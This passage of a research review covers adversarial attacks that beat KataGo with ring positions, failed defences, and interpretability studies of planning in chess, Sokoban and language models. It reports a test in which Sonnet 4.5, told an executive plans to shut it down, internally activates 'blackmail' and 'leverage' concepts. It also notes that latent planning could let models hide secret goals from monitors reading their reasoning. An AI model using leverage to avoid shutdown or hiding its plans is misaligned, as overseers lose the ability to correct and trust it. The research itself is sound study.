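Breaking the ring also changed the network's activations. Each layer has many channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels changed across the whole board. Earlier layers had no comparable change. Moving a stone in a ring that was already broken didn't have this effect, so the channels weren't reacting to just any small change. Training KataGo on cyclic positions altered the same channels.

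These channels seem closely connected to the mistake, but they may not be its source, because the trained and untrained networks began to diverge several layers earlier. The researchers also didn't test whether altering the channels would improve KataGo's judgement.

David Wu, who created KataGo, hypothesises that the error comes from how the network counts liberties. To judge a group, the network has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, this information can travel back to where it started. If the network can't detect that it has already counted a liberty, it will count it repeatedly, and the group will look extremely safe. This fits KataGo's overconfidence, though the activation study doesn't confirm it.

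### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began training it on cyclic positions in December 2022. Wu picked the positions by hand from the adversary's games, and about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from them. Within months the original adversary was winning almost no games, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of its games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

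In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
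| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer in place of KataGo's usual network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of moves that the repetition rule forbids.

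Search is much more effective against this attack, and the attack's success rate falls sharply beyond about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could make it work when KataGo used a single visit but not when it used 256 or 512. The trap takes a small, fixed number of moves, so a deeper search finds it. An attacker building a ring can make the capture take more moves.

KataGo's developers added positions from both December attacks to its training data. By May 2024, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero, and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that builds larger rings, and it beat the May network in most games.

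For the second defence, they repeated the cycle nine times. KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, usually by a wide margin, but the ninth adversary, which it hadn't trained against, could still beat it. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% of games, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences, so nine rounds covered only a small part of what an attacker might try.

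The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from nearby points, and this could make it hard to recognise a large ring. Letting each layer use information from a wider area had not helped, according to replies to comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a transformer from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals.

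A Go program built on a transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional programs. On an 11-by-11 board, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break a ring of stones, its estimate dropped to 1.7%. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it. The weakness therefore more likely comes from self-play training, or deep learning in general, than from the convolutional design.

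The latest of these networks dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers also began releasing larger, stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. KataGo's site lists new releases and further training in 2025, so the 56% figure may not apply to the current program.

### Whether KataGo understood group safety

One reading of these results is that KataGo learned signs that usually accompany a group's safety, rather than what makes a group safe. A ring produces those signs even when the group is about to die. The single-stone comparisons are the best evidence for this reading, because a player who understands liberties and eyes wouldn't judge a group differently because of a stone that affects neither.

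The main reply is that training put almost no pressure on KataGo to learn to handle large rings. Tseng and colleagues attribute a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* to KataGo's developer. The commenter estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Handling them correctly probably requires a more complicated procedure, which would take up network capacity that could be used for common positions. Small rings around a single eye appear constantly, and the network should have no trouble with them.

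This explains the original failure well, but less of what happened after KataGo began to train on rings. The network learned to beat the particular attacks in its training data, then lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. People handle all of these equally easily. In the nine-round experiment, nearly a fifth of the games were against an attacker that built rings, so rarity can't be the whole explanation there. The network seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning the rule that covers them all. AlphaZero-style training has a similar difficulty with the matchstick game Nim.

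People have blind spots too, but we don't know what an equally thorough search would find in a human player, because nobody can play a million games against a professional who never learns from them. Still, the mistake that the cyclic attack exploits doesn't much resemble ordinary human error, because a person of modest ability can see the danger and explain it. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

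Surviving the attack doesn't prove understanding. At one stage of the adversary's training, a weak early version of KataGo resisted the attack better than the strongest version did. As human beginners often do, the weak version made many unnecessary captures when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save its large group.

### Predicting an unfamiliar opponent

During training, KataGo's network also learns to predict the opponent's next move, but the program doesn't use this prediction when it plays. Its search instead picks the opponent's moves the same way it picks KataGo's own. The adversary's strange opening therefore only made KataGo more confident, whereas a person might have suspected that the opponent had a reason for playing that way.

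A better forecast of the adversary's moves could have made up for some of the network's bad judgement. In the example with a capture six moves away, three of the moves are the adversary's. If KataGo's search predicted those three correctly, about four of its 4,096 visits would reach the capture, instead of almost none. We could test this by having the search use the adversary's network to predict its moves. But a player who judges the ring correctly doesn't need this forecast. The novices who beat the adversary had no model of it, and could capture the stones inside the ring without one.

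Wang and colleagues tested whether the adversary played better when it predicted KataGo's moves more accurately. The adversary normally assumed that KataGo would play without search, so it sometimes delayed a capture because it predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. They took five positions in which the adversary had thrown away a won game against KataGo with a million visits, and changed only its prediction, by also simulating some of KataGo's search. With enough simulated search, the adversary found the right move in all five. The number of simulated visits it needed ranged from 10 in one position to 100,000 in another.

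This shows that a good opponent model can decide a game. The researchers had given the adversary KataGo's network, so the result doesn't show that the adversary could form such a model by watching its opponent.

The adversary's skill was also narrow. After it trained against the May 2023 version of KataGo, its win rate against the 2022 version fell from 97% to 56%. It needed an opponent that stayed the same. KataGo learns nothing between games, so it can fall for the same trap every time.

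## Look-ahead inside game-playing networks

Game results can expose a program's weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo did, but they reveal little about how its network chooses a move. To find out whether a network looks ahead, researchers have to examine its activations as it chooses a move.

### Reading and altering activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. They might record the activations for thousands of chess positions, label each position with the move that comes two turns later, and train the probe on most of these examples. If the probe then predicts the right move for the remaining positions, the activations must contain that information in an easily readable form.

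Information about an agent's future may be present in its network without affecting what the agent does. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained an agent to find food and water in a simulated landscape, and could predict its position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state. They call this a strong indicator of planning, but an agent that heads for familiar food patches out of habit would also be predictable. The evidence would be stronger if changing the predicted position inside the network had made the agent change course.

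A probe can also calculate a future move itself instead of reading it from the network. A chess position determines the best line of play, so a powerful enough probe could work out a future move from any accurate representation of the board. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. If that probe does nearly as well, the original result is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

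Activation patching tests whether a network uses information contained in its activations. Researchers run the network on two nearly identical positions with different best moves. They then rerun it on the first position, replacing a small part of its activations with the values from the second. If the network's preferred move changes, its choice depended on information in that part. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the network may store the same information in several places.

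In ablation, researchers remove part of a network, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the network then plays worse, the part mattered. But removing almost any part can disrupt a network, so it is useful to compare the effect with that of removing other parts of a similar size.

Taufeeque and colleagues could predict their Sokoban network's moves from its activations much more reliably than they could change those moves by editing the activations. One probe predicted which way the player would walk from each square, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 72 out of 100. But when they edited the activations to make this probe predict a different direction, the player followed the new direction only 7% of the time. A probe for the directions in which boxes would move scored 86, and the same kind of edit worked 49% of the time. They therefore say that a network causally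 represents a plan only if a simple probe can read the plan and changing the activations changes the behaviour to match.

### A future move in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* applies all three techniques to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, run without the program's tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a word, so every square has its own activations in every layer. To score a move, the network uses only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

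Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, had learned to imitate the results of tree searches, in its case those run by an earlier version of Leela. That is a good reason to expect some look-ahead.

The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the network's side makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 for checkmate.

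The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess, filtered to keep those that were hard to solve by intuition. A much smaller chess network had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela had to give each at least 50%. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met these conditions.

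For patching, they altered each puzzle slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They chose changes that ruined the correct move but hardly affected the small network's opinion of it. A black knight on g2, for example, would guard h4 and prevent the checkmate. They measured the effect of patching by the fall in the log odds of the correct move,

$$\log \frac{p}{1 - p},$$

where $p$ is the probability Leela gives it.

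Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, the researchers also found which other square lowered the log odds most when patched, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. The average fall for these squares was only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

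The researchers then traced how this information reaches the first move through attention heads, which carry information between squares. Patching one of Leela's 360 heads, the twelfth in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other. This head often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and it did far more damage than removing the other 4,095 together.

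Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do after a future move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

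A probe trained on Leela to predict the third move's landing square, given the first move's, was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy. The probe was tested only on puzzles that had one clear continuation and that Leela had already solved, which partly explains its high accuracy.

The probe shows that the information is present, and the patching and ablation results show that Leela's choice of move depends on it. This is good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, and it is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the rest, the effects were generally weaker, and removing the one special attention weight did less damage than removing all the others.

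### Longer lines and alternative moves

Diogo Cruz extended these experiments in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found signs that Leela uses information about the fifth and seventh moves within a single pass. The evidence for the seventh move, which is the fourth by Leela's own side, was weak. His probe for that move was only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and patching its square had a small effect.

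The fifth move's importance varied a lot between puzzles. Patching its square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move, but hardly any when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. The head that connects the third move to the first also carried information back from the fifth, and a little from the seventh. It responded to similar arrangements of squares at different depths, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism instead of learning a separate rule for each depth. This head mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more in those that didn't.

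Cruz also looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move needed a clear continuation, and the important squares of the two resulting lines had to differ. About 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles qualified. When he patched the square of the third move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely.

Leela therefore seems to represent a continuation for each of the two moves. It may not need a separate step to compare them, because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's. Even so, this is closer to search than what the evidence from single lines shows, because information about each move's future affects its score, and the network chooses the move with the better score.

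### What the network represents about the opponent's replies

When an opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's moves, Cruz could measure its effect separately. Patching that square, by contrast, had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles. Yet his probes could read the squares of the replies with high accuracy. Probes on a random network also did fairly well on the second move, so part of this accuracy did not depend on what the network had learned. The fourth move, which is the opponent's, was harder to read than the player's fifth move.

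Leela may store the replies without using them, but this experiment isn't a good test of that. If patching removed all trace of Black's pawn capture from the knight puzzle, the knight sacrifice would not look any worse to White. Overlooking the opponent's best reply usually makes a move look better, if it changes anything, so it shouldn't make the network abandon the correct move. Jenner and colleagues suggest this explanation for the same finding in their own puzzles. They also note that the replies were mostly obvious, so the network may not have had to work them out in a way that patching could detect. Cruz adds that patching can miss indirect effects spread across several parts of the network.

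A better test would use positions where a tempting move fails because of one particular reply. If Leela rejects the move because of that reply, patching the reply's square should make Leela choose the move. Both studies instead measured whether patching made the correct move less likely.

Experiments on a newer Leela network provide some causal evidence that the opponent's defences affect the network's choice of move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approximated each part of the network with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Many correspond to something recognisable, such as the squares that an enemy rook defends. The researchers removed features one at a time and measured how this changed a move's probability and the later features.

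Lin and colleagues examined in detail a position where White could give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move only 29%, compared with 36% for a pawn capture and 26% for a different queen capture. A black rook defended squares from f7, and features for that defence contributed to the network's assessment of the checkmating move. Lin and colleagues trace the network's uncertainty to features that gave too much weight to a defensive consideration involving the pawn on g2. Missing the checkmate doesn't fit with reliable search, which would find it by looking one move ahead.

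Across positions, the computations for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel. This fits Cruz's finding that the important head handles two lines independently. But a feature for the squares a rook defends only describes what the opponent can do, and doesn't predict which reply it will choose.

The version of Leela that Jenner et al. and Cruz studied receives only the current position, with no record of earlier moves or games. Any replies it predicts are therefore ones that any strong player might make, rather than predictions about a particular opponent.

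### Pattern recognition or calculation

p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argues that Leela could produce these results by recognising patterns that span several moves. A player who has seen many knight sacrifices on g6 learns that they tend to work when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. The player also learns to check that nothing guards h4. Hiding h4 would spoil this player's judgement, as it spoils Leela's, even if the player never imagines the position after the sacrifice.

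To test this, p.b. used the network's other output, its estimate of who will win. A player who chooses a move because they have seen the checkmate should be confident of winning. From almost 194,000 composed chess problems, p.b. selected 1,895 in which White had exactly one winning move.

Leela chose the winning move in slightly more than half of the checkmate problems, but its average estimate of White's chance of winning was only about 40% in the problems it solved and about 30% in those it failed. It also solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, although calculation normally gets harder with length. When White was far enough behind in material, the estimate dropped to zero on average, even in positions where Leela had picked the winning move.

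A member of Jenner's team replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, in which case it would have found the first move mainly because it looked natural. The team had tried to exclude such cases from the original study by dropping any puzzle that the small network could solve. The team member also accepted that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns.

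The post's conclusion that calculation can't be responsible for a substantial part of Leela's skill is too strong, because composed problems look very different from the games Leela learned from, and its estimates of winning may be unreliable in them. But the results are a good reason not to generalise from Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, which were a small, carefully chosen share of a collection that was already unusually tactical. Finding look-ahead in those puzzles doesn't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, let alone that it has a search procedure that would work in any position.

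The two sides also disagree about where pattern recognition ends. A network could learn the sacrifice only for these exact squares, for any file, or for any piece that can deliver the final check. Each step makes the pattern more general, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes calculation. The heads that follow the movement of each piece, and the head that works at several depths, are evidence of fairly general machinery, but the large differences Cruz found between types of puzzle suggest more specialised machinery.

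In discussion of the original study, p.b. proposed an experiment that could help distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition. Researchers would train a network to choose moves and to recognise forced checkmates, but leave one type of checkmate out of the recognition training. A network that looks ahead could still recognise this type by following its own chosen moves to the end, while one that relies on patterns would have nothing to connect those positions with checkmate. The reply was that a network might pass this test without calculating, particularly if the missing type was narrow and both tasks shared most of the network.

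### Correct moves that later layers override

Leela may compute a winning line but play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues by switching off everything after a given layer and checking which move the network then chose. Its playing strength rose slowly through the middle layers, reaching 1,082 Elo after layer 10, and then much faster, to 2,268 for the complete network.

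In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. The researchers applied Jenner and colleagues' filters and found 8,648 puzzles of this kind, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Patching, ablation and probing gave similar results on the two sets, although the effects of patching and ablation were somewhat smaller in the unsolved puzzles. The network therefore still represented the winning line in the puzzles it failed, and this representation raised the probability of the correct move, but not enough to make it the network's top choice.

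Most of the lost solutions were aggressive. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were biased towards safe play, which works well in most of Leela's games. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This supports their explanation of why the solutions disappeared, but it doesn't show that Leela would play better overall, since an adjustment towards aggression naturally helps in puzzles with aggressive solutions.

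In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it played. A search program that compared these two estimates would have selected the correct move.

A future move that a network represents can influence its choice without deciding it, so reading a plan from the middle layers is not a reliable way to predict what the network will do. Jenner and colleagues could not have seen this in their results because they kept only puzzles that Leela solved.

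### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, researchers can compare a network's internal plan with every move it makes afterwards. They have mostly studied a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has a grid of memory cells that matches the board, so each square has its own set of numbers. Three layers update this memory three times each before every move, for a total of nine rounds of computation, and the network carries the memory forward to the next move.

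The network had no built-in search procedure or simulator of the game. It learned from rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level, with a small penalty for each step. Guez and colleagues argued that it must be planning, partly because it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps of computation raised the success rate by 4.7%. But extra time could also help a network for reasons other than planning.

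To look for the plan itself, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's memory at each square, the direction from which the player would next enter that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

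The paths changed as the network computed. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and often several grew at once. In some levels, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from this wait only after it had learned to represent the plan fairly accurately.

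To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built simple levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They then altered the network's memory to suppress the short route and mark the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random changes of about the same size.

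| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | Same, with random changes | Box takes the long route | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The drawn arrows changed to match the new route, so the intervention seems to have worked by changing the plan. The results for random changes varied widely across attempts, but the difference is large, especially in the third layer.

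Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test, on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their success rate for box movements was 49%, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and needed only one to work. Many failures came from directions that would have trapped a box. In most cases, when they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it formed a better one and followed it.

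The player also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving the network six steps of thinking time at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, standing still replaced many of the circles. The network had apparently learned to delay when its plan wasn't ready.

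### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. The memory consists of 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board. They identified 59 of these as path channels, which mark where the player or a box should move in particular directions. The planning works roughly like this:

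1. The network marks short pieces of path leading away from the boxes and the player, and others leading towards the targets.
2. It extends each piece by one square at a time. It prefers to continue straight and turns when it can't go further. Walls and targets stop the extension.
3. If a path reaches a dead end, negative values spread back along it and weaken the whole path.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

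The second step resembles a transition model, which predicts the result of an action in a planning program. The third and fourth steps use the strength of the activations much as a planner uses a value function, to drop bad paths and choose between good ones. Because paths grow from both ends, the procedure resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet.

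The researchers tested parts of this account by disrupting the network. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the network at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this competition, both routes stayed active. In another experiment, when they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

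The team's earlier paper found little evidence of search, but it looked for a value attached to each complete plan. The network instead spreads the value of a route over its squares and compares routes piece by piece, which is still a form of search, though an unusual one.

Unlike a classical planner, the network plans for each box separately, doesn't represent complete future boards, and doesn't record the length of a route in its values. It still tends to choose short routes because they connect to the target first. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, some of which seem to matter on difficult levels.

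The Sokoban studies come closer than the chess studies to showing a learned planning procedure from beginning to end. But this procedure is much easier to use in Sokoban because no opponent can block a route that the network has worked out backwards from a target. Boxes move only when the player pushes them. When two routes compete, the network can always keep the one that is better for the player.

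In chess, the opponent makes every second move, so a similar procedure would have to find the best move for each side in turn, as minimax does. The clearest mechanism researchers have found in Leela instead links the player's own moves to one another.

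## Planning inside language models

Leela's network links a later move to an earlier one. In a language model, the equivalent would be a link between a word the model is going to write and the words that lead up to it. A model produces one token at a time and can't revise it, so it can easily reach the end of a line of verse with no suitable rhyme available. One way to avoid this is to choose the rhyme early and write towards it.

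### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen call planning latent when the model never writes the plan down. They require both forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words before it.

The ability to read a future word from the activations meets neither condition. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to continue the sequence. Forward planning alone isn't enough either. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't shape the text in between.

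### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into simpler features, much as Lin and colleagues did with Leela's, and traced how these contributed to each word:

1. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit".
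2. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like".
3. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.
4. When they added features for "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme.

Changing these features altered both the last word and the words leading up to it, so the experiment meets both conditions. The change worked only at the line break. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the researchers' added word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans.

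Having two candidate rhymes active at once is a small step towards search, but the experiment didn't show that the model compared the lines each would lead to. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) also found that models keep information about correct continuations that they don't use.

Anthropic has since found the same behaviour in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, identifies, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that on average makes the model more likely to write that word at some point. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the pattern for "fight" was active at the start of the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced this pattern with the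 one for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light", changing the word before the rhyme to suit it.

The researchers also removed the most active patterns throughout the text, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, but its sonnets were worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It also got worse at translating and summarising, so the patterns do more than store plans.

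### How planning grows with scale

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to find out when this ability appears. One task tested the choice between "a" and "an" before a planned noun, as in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant".

All five models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer needed "a", which is much more common than "an". The two smallest models never wrote "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, but only the largest model was right in more than 80% of the cases that needed "an".

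The researchers then changed the features for the planned noun. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong. This happened even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect on "a", presumably because a model can write the default article without a plan.

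The models also planned in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the next word will be "1". They may treat "an accountant" as one long word, but it's much less plausible that "is 1" is a single unit. Models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but didn't adjust the earlier word to match, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

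These plans cover only a word or two. Couplets require longer plans, and the Qwen models planned much less than Claude when writing them. The largest Qwen model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually wrote most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of that line, attention heads retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to 40% of couplets. The rest of the line also changed, but not in a way that better suited the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and changed lines, then had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about as often with either wording. The models planned the rhyme ahead (forward planning) but showed little sign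 of choosing earlier words to lead up to it (backward planning).

In a few couplets, though, features for a word such as "night" became active early enough to help produce "in the night". When the researchers activated features like these in ordinary stories, the larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around the word. The ability to plan a short phrase ahead therefore seems to be emerging in the largest models studied. The study can't show how far ahead the much stronger models of late 2026 plan.

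Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan backward. As in Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs, a model in training always sees the correct earlier words, so it never has to continue from its own badly chosen "a". Reinforcement learning on text the model has written may create more pressure to plan, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this. The question matters for safety because researchers have caught models pursuing secret goals by reading the models' written reasoning, and a model with strong latent planning might not need to write its plan down.

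### Where the rhyme is stored

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reported planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which had one billion parameters. They used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push it in a chosen direction. To steer from "sick" rhymes to "pain" rhymes, for example, they subtracted the average activation at the ends of "sick" lines from the average at the ends of "pain" lines, and added the result at a single token.

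Steering changed the final rhyme and the words before it. The researchers then gave the models only the second line, without its last word, and asked them to complete it. The models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. One steered line began "Soaring above bathed in golden", which makes "light" an easy guess.

The two studies probably disagree less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so their models could retrieve the new rhyme from it however the second line was worded. Maar and colleagues removed it, so their test could detect much smaller adjustments to the wording. They also found that in one model, Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry most of the rhyme information affect the wording mainly near the end of the line. Both results make sense if these models prepare the last few words for the rhyme but rarely the whole line.

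Steering at the last word of the first line has another weakness, because it may change which word the model rhymes with. The model could then find a rhyme at the last moment without planning it. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it comes after the word to be rhymed. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in 14 models from three families.

Their probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and did so more clearly in larger models. They then replaced the activations at each position with those from a poem with a different rhyme (activation patching). The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other poem's rhyme when they patched every layer.

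| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3 27B was the only one of the 14 models to make much use of the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, it switched from using the information at the last word to using it at the line break. Five attention heads moved most of that information between the two positions. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Qwen and Llama models in the table are larger. Maar and colleagues had likewise found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3 27B and Gemma-2 9B. Ma and Rui don't know why Gemma-3 27B differs, and their patching used only five pairs of poems.

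The other 13 models could still be planning. By the later layers, a model may have worked out possible rhymes and stored them at the last word itself, where patching had a large effect. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, not whether the model had prepared the words leading up to it. They located the information that determines the rhyme, which is only part of what Hanna and Ameisen require for planning.

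Tests on couplets may also overstate how far ahead models usually plan, because the form makes it predictable that a rhyme is coming and roughly where. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

### From a rhyme to an opponent

When a model plans a rhyme, it writes every word between the plan and the rhyme. In a game, the model doesn't control the opponent's reply, which depends on the model's own move. In the small game tree from the first section, a planner rejects move A because the opponent can answer with the reply worth −4. To do this internally, a model would have to represent that reply, connect it with A rather than B, and lower its estimate of A's value as a result, none of which is required to plan a rhyme.

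Language models have some of the abilities that planning requires. Claude Opus 4.5 can calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, and 21, 42 and 49 become prominent in its activations in that order, so it can carry out a short chain of calculations before it answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The activation patterns for "leverage" and "blackmail" became active before the model had written anything. This suggests that the model had recognised a strategic opportunity, but it doesn't show that the model had predicted what the executive would do if threatened.

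As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have found a language model's internal representation of an opponent's specific reply to a move the model is considering. The closest studies look for information about what kind of player the opponent is.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated two-action games against opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability. Just before a model acted, a probe could read those probabilities from its activations more accurately than the model could state them. Because these opponents don't react to anything, the probabilities are the best possible forecast of their next action. But a probe given only the record of past moves did nearly as well, so the activations may contain little more than a count of those moves.

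The tally had some influence on play. When the researchers steered the activations towards a different opponent strategy, the model's choices moved closer to those it made against that kind of opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. But the models left most of the information unused. A player who chose the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games, partly because the models were biased towards whichever action was labelled "A".

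Xie and colleagues found nearly the reverse in GPT-5.4, which responded well to a correct belief about its opponent but struggled to form one. Many of the opponents in the study learned from the other player's moves, so counting past actions was not enough to predict them.

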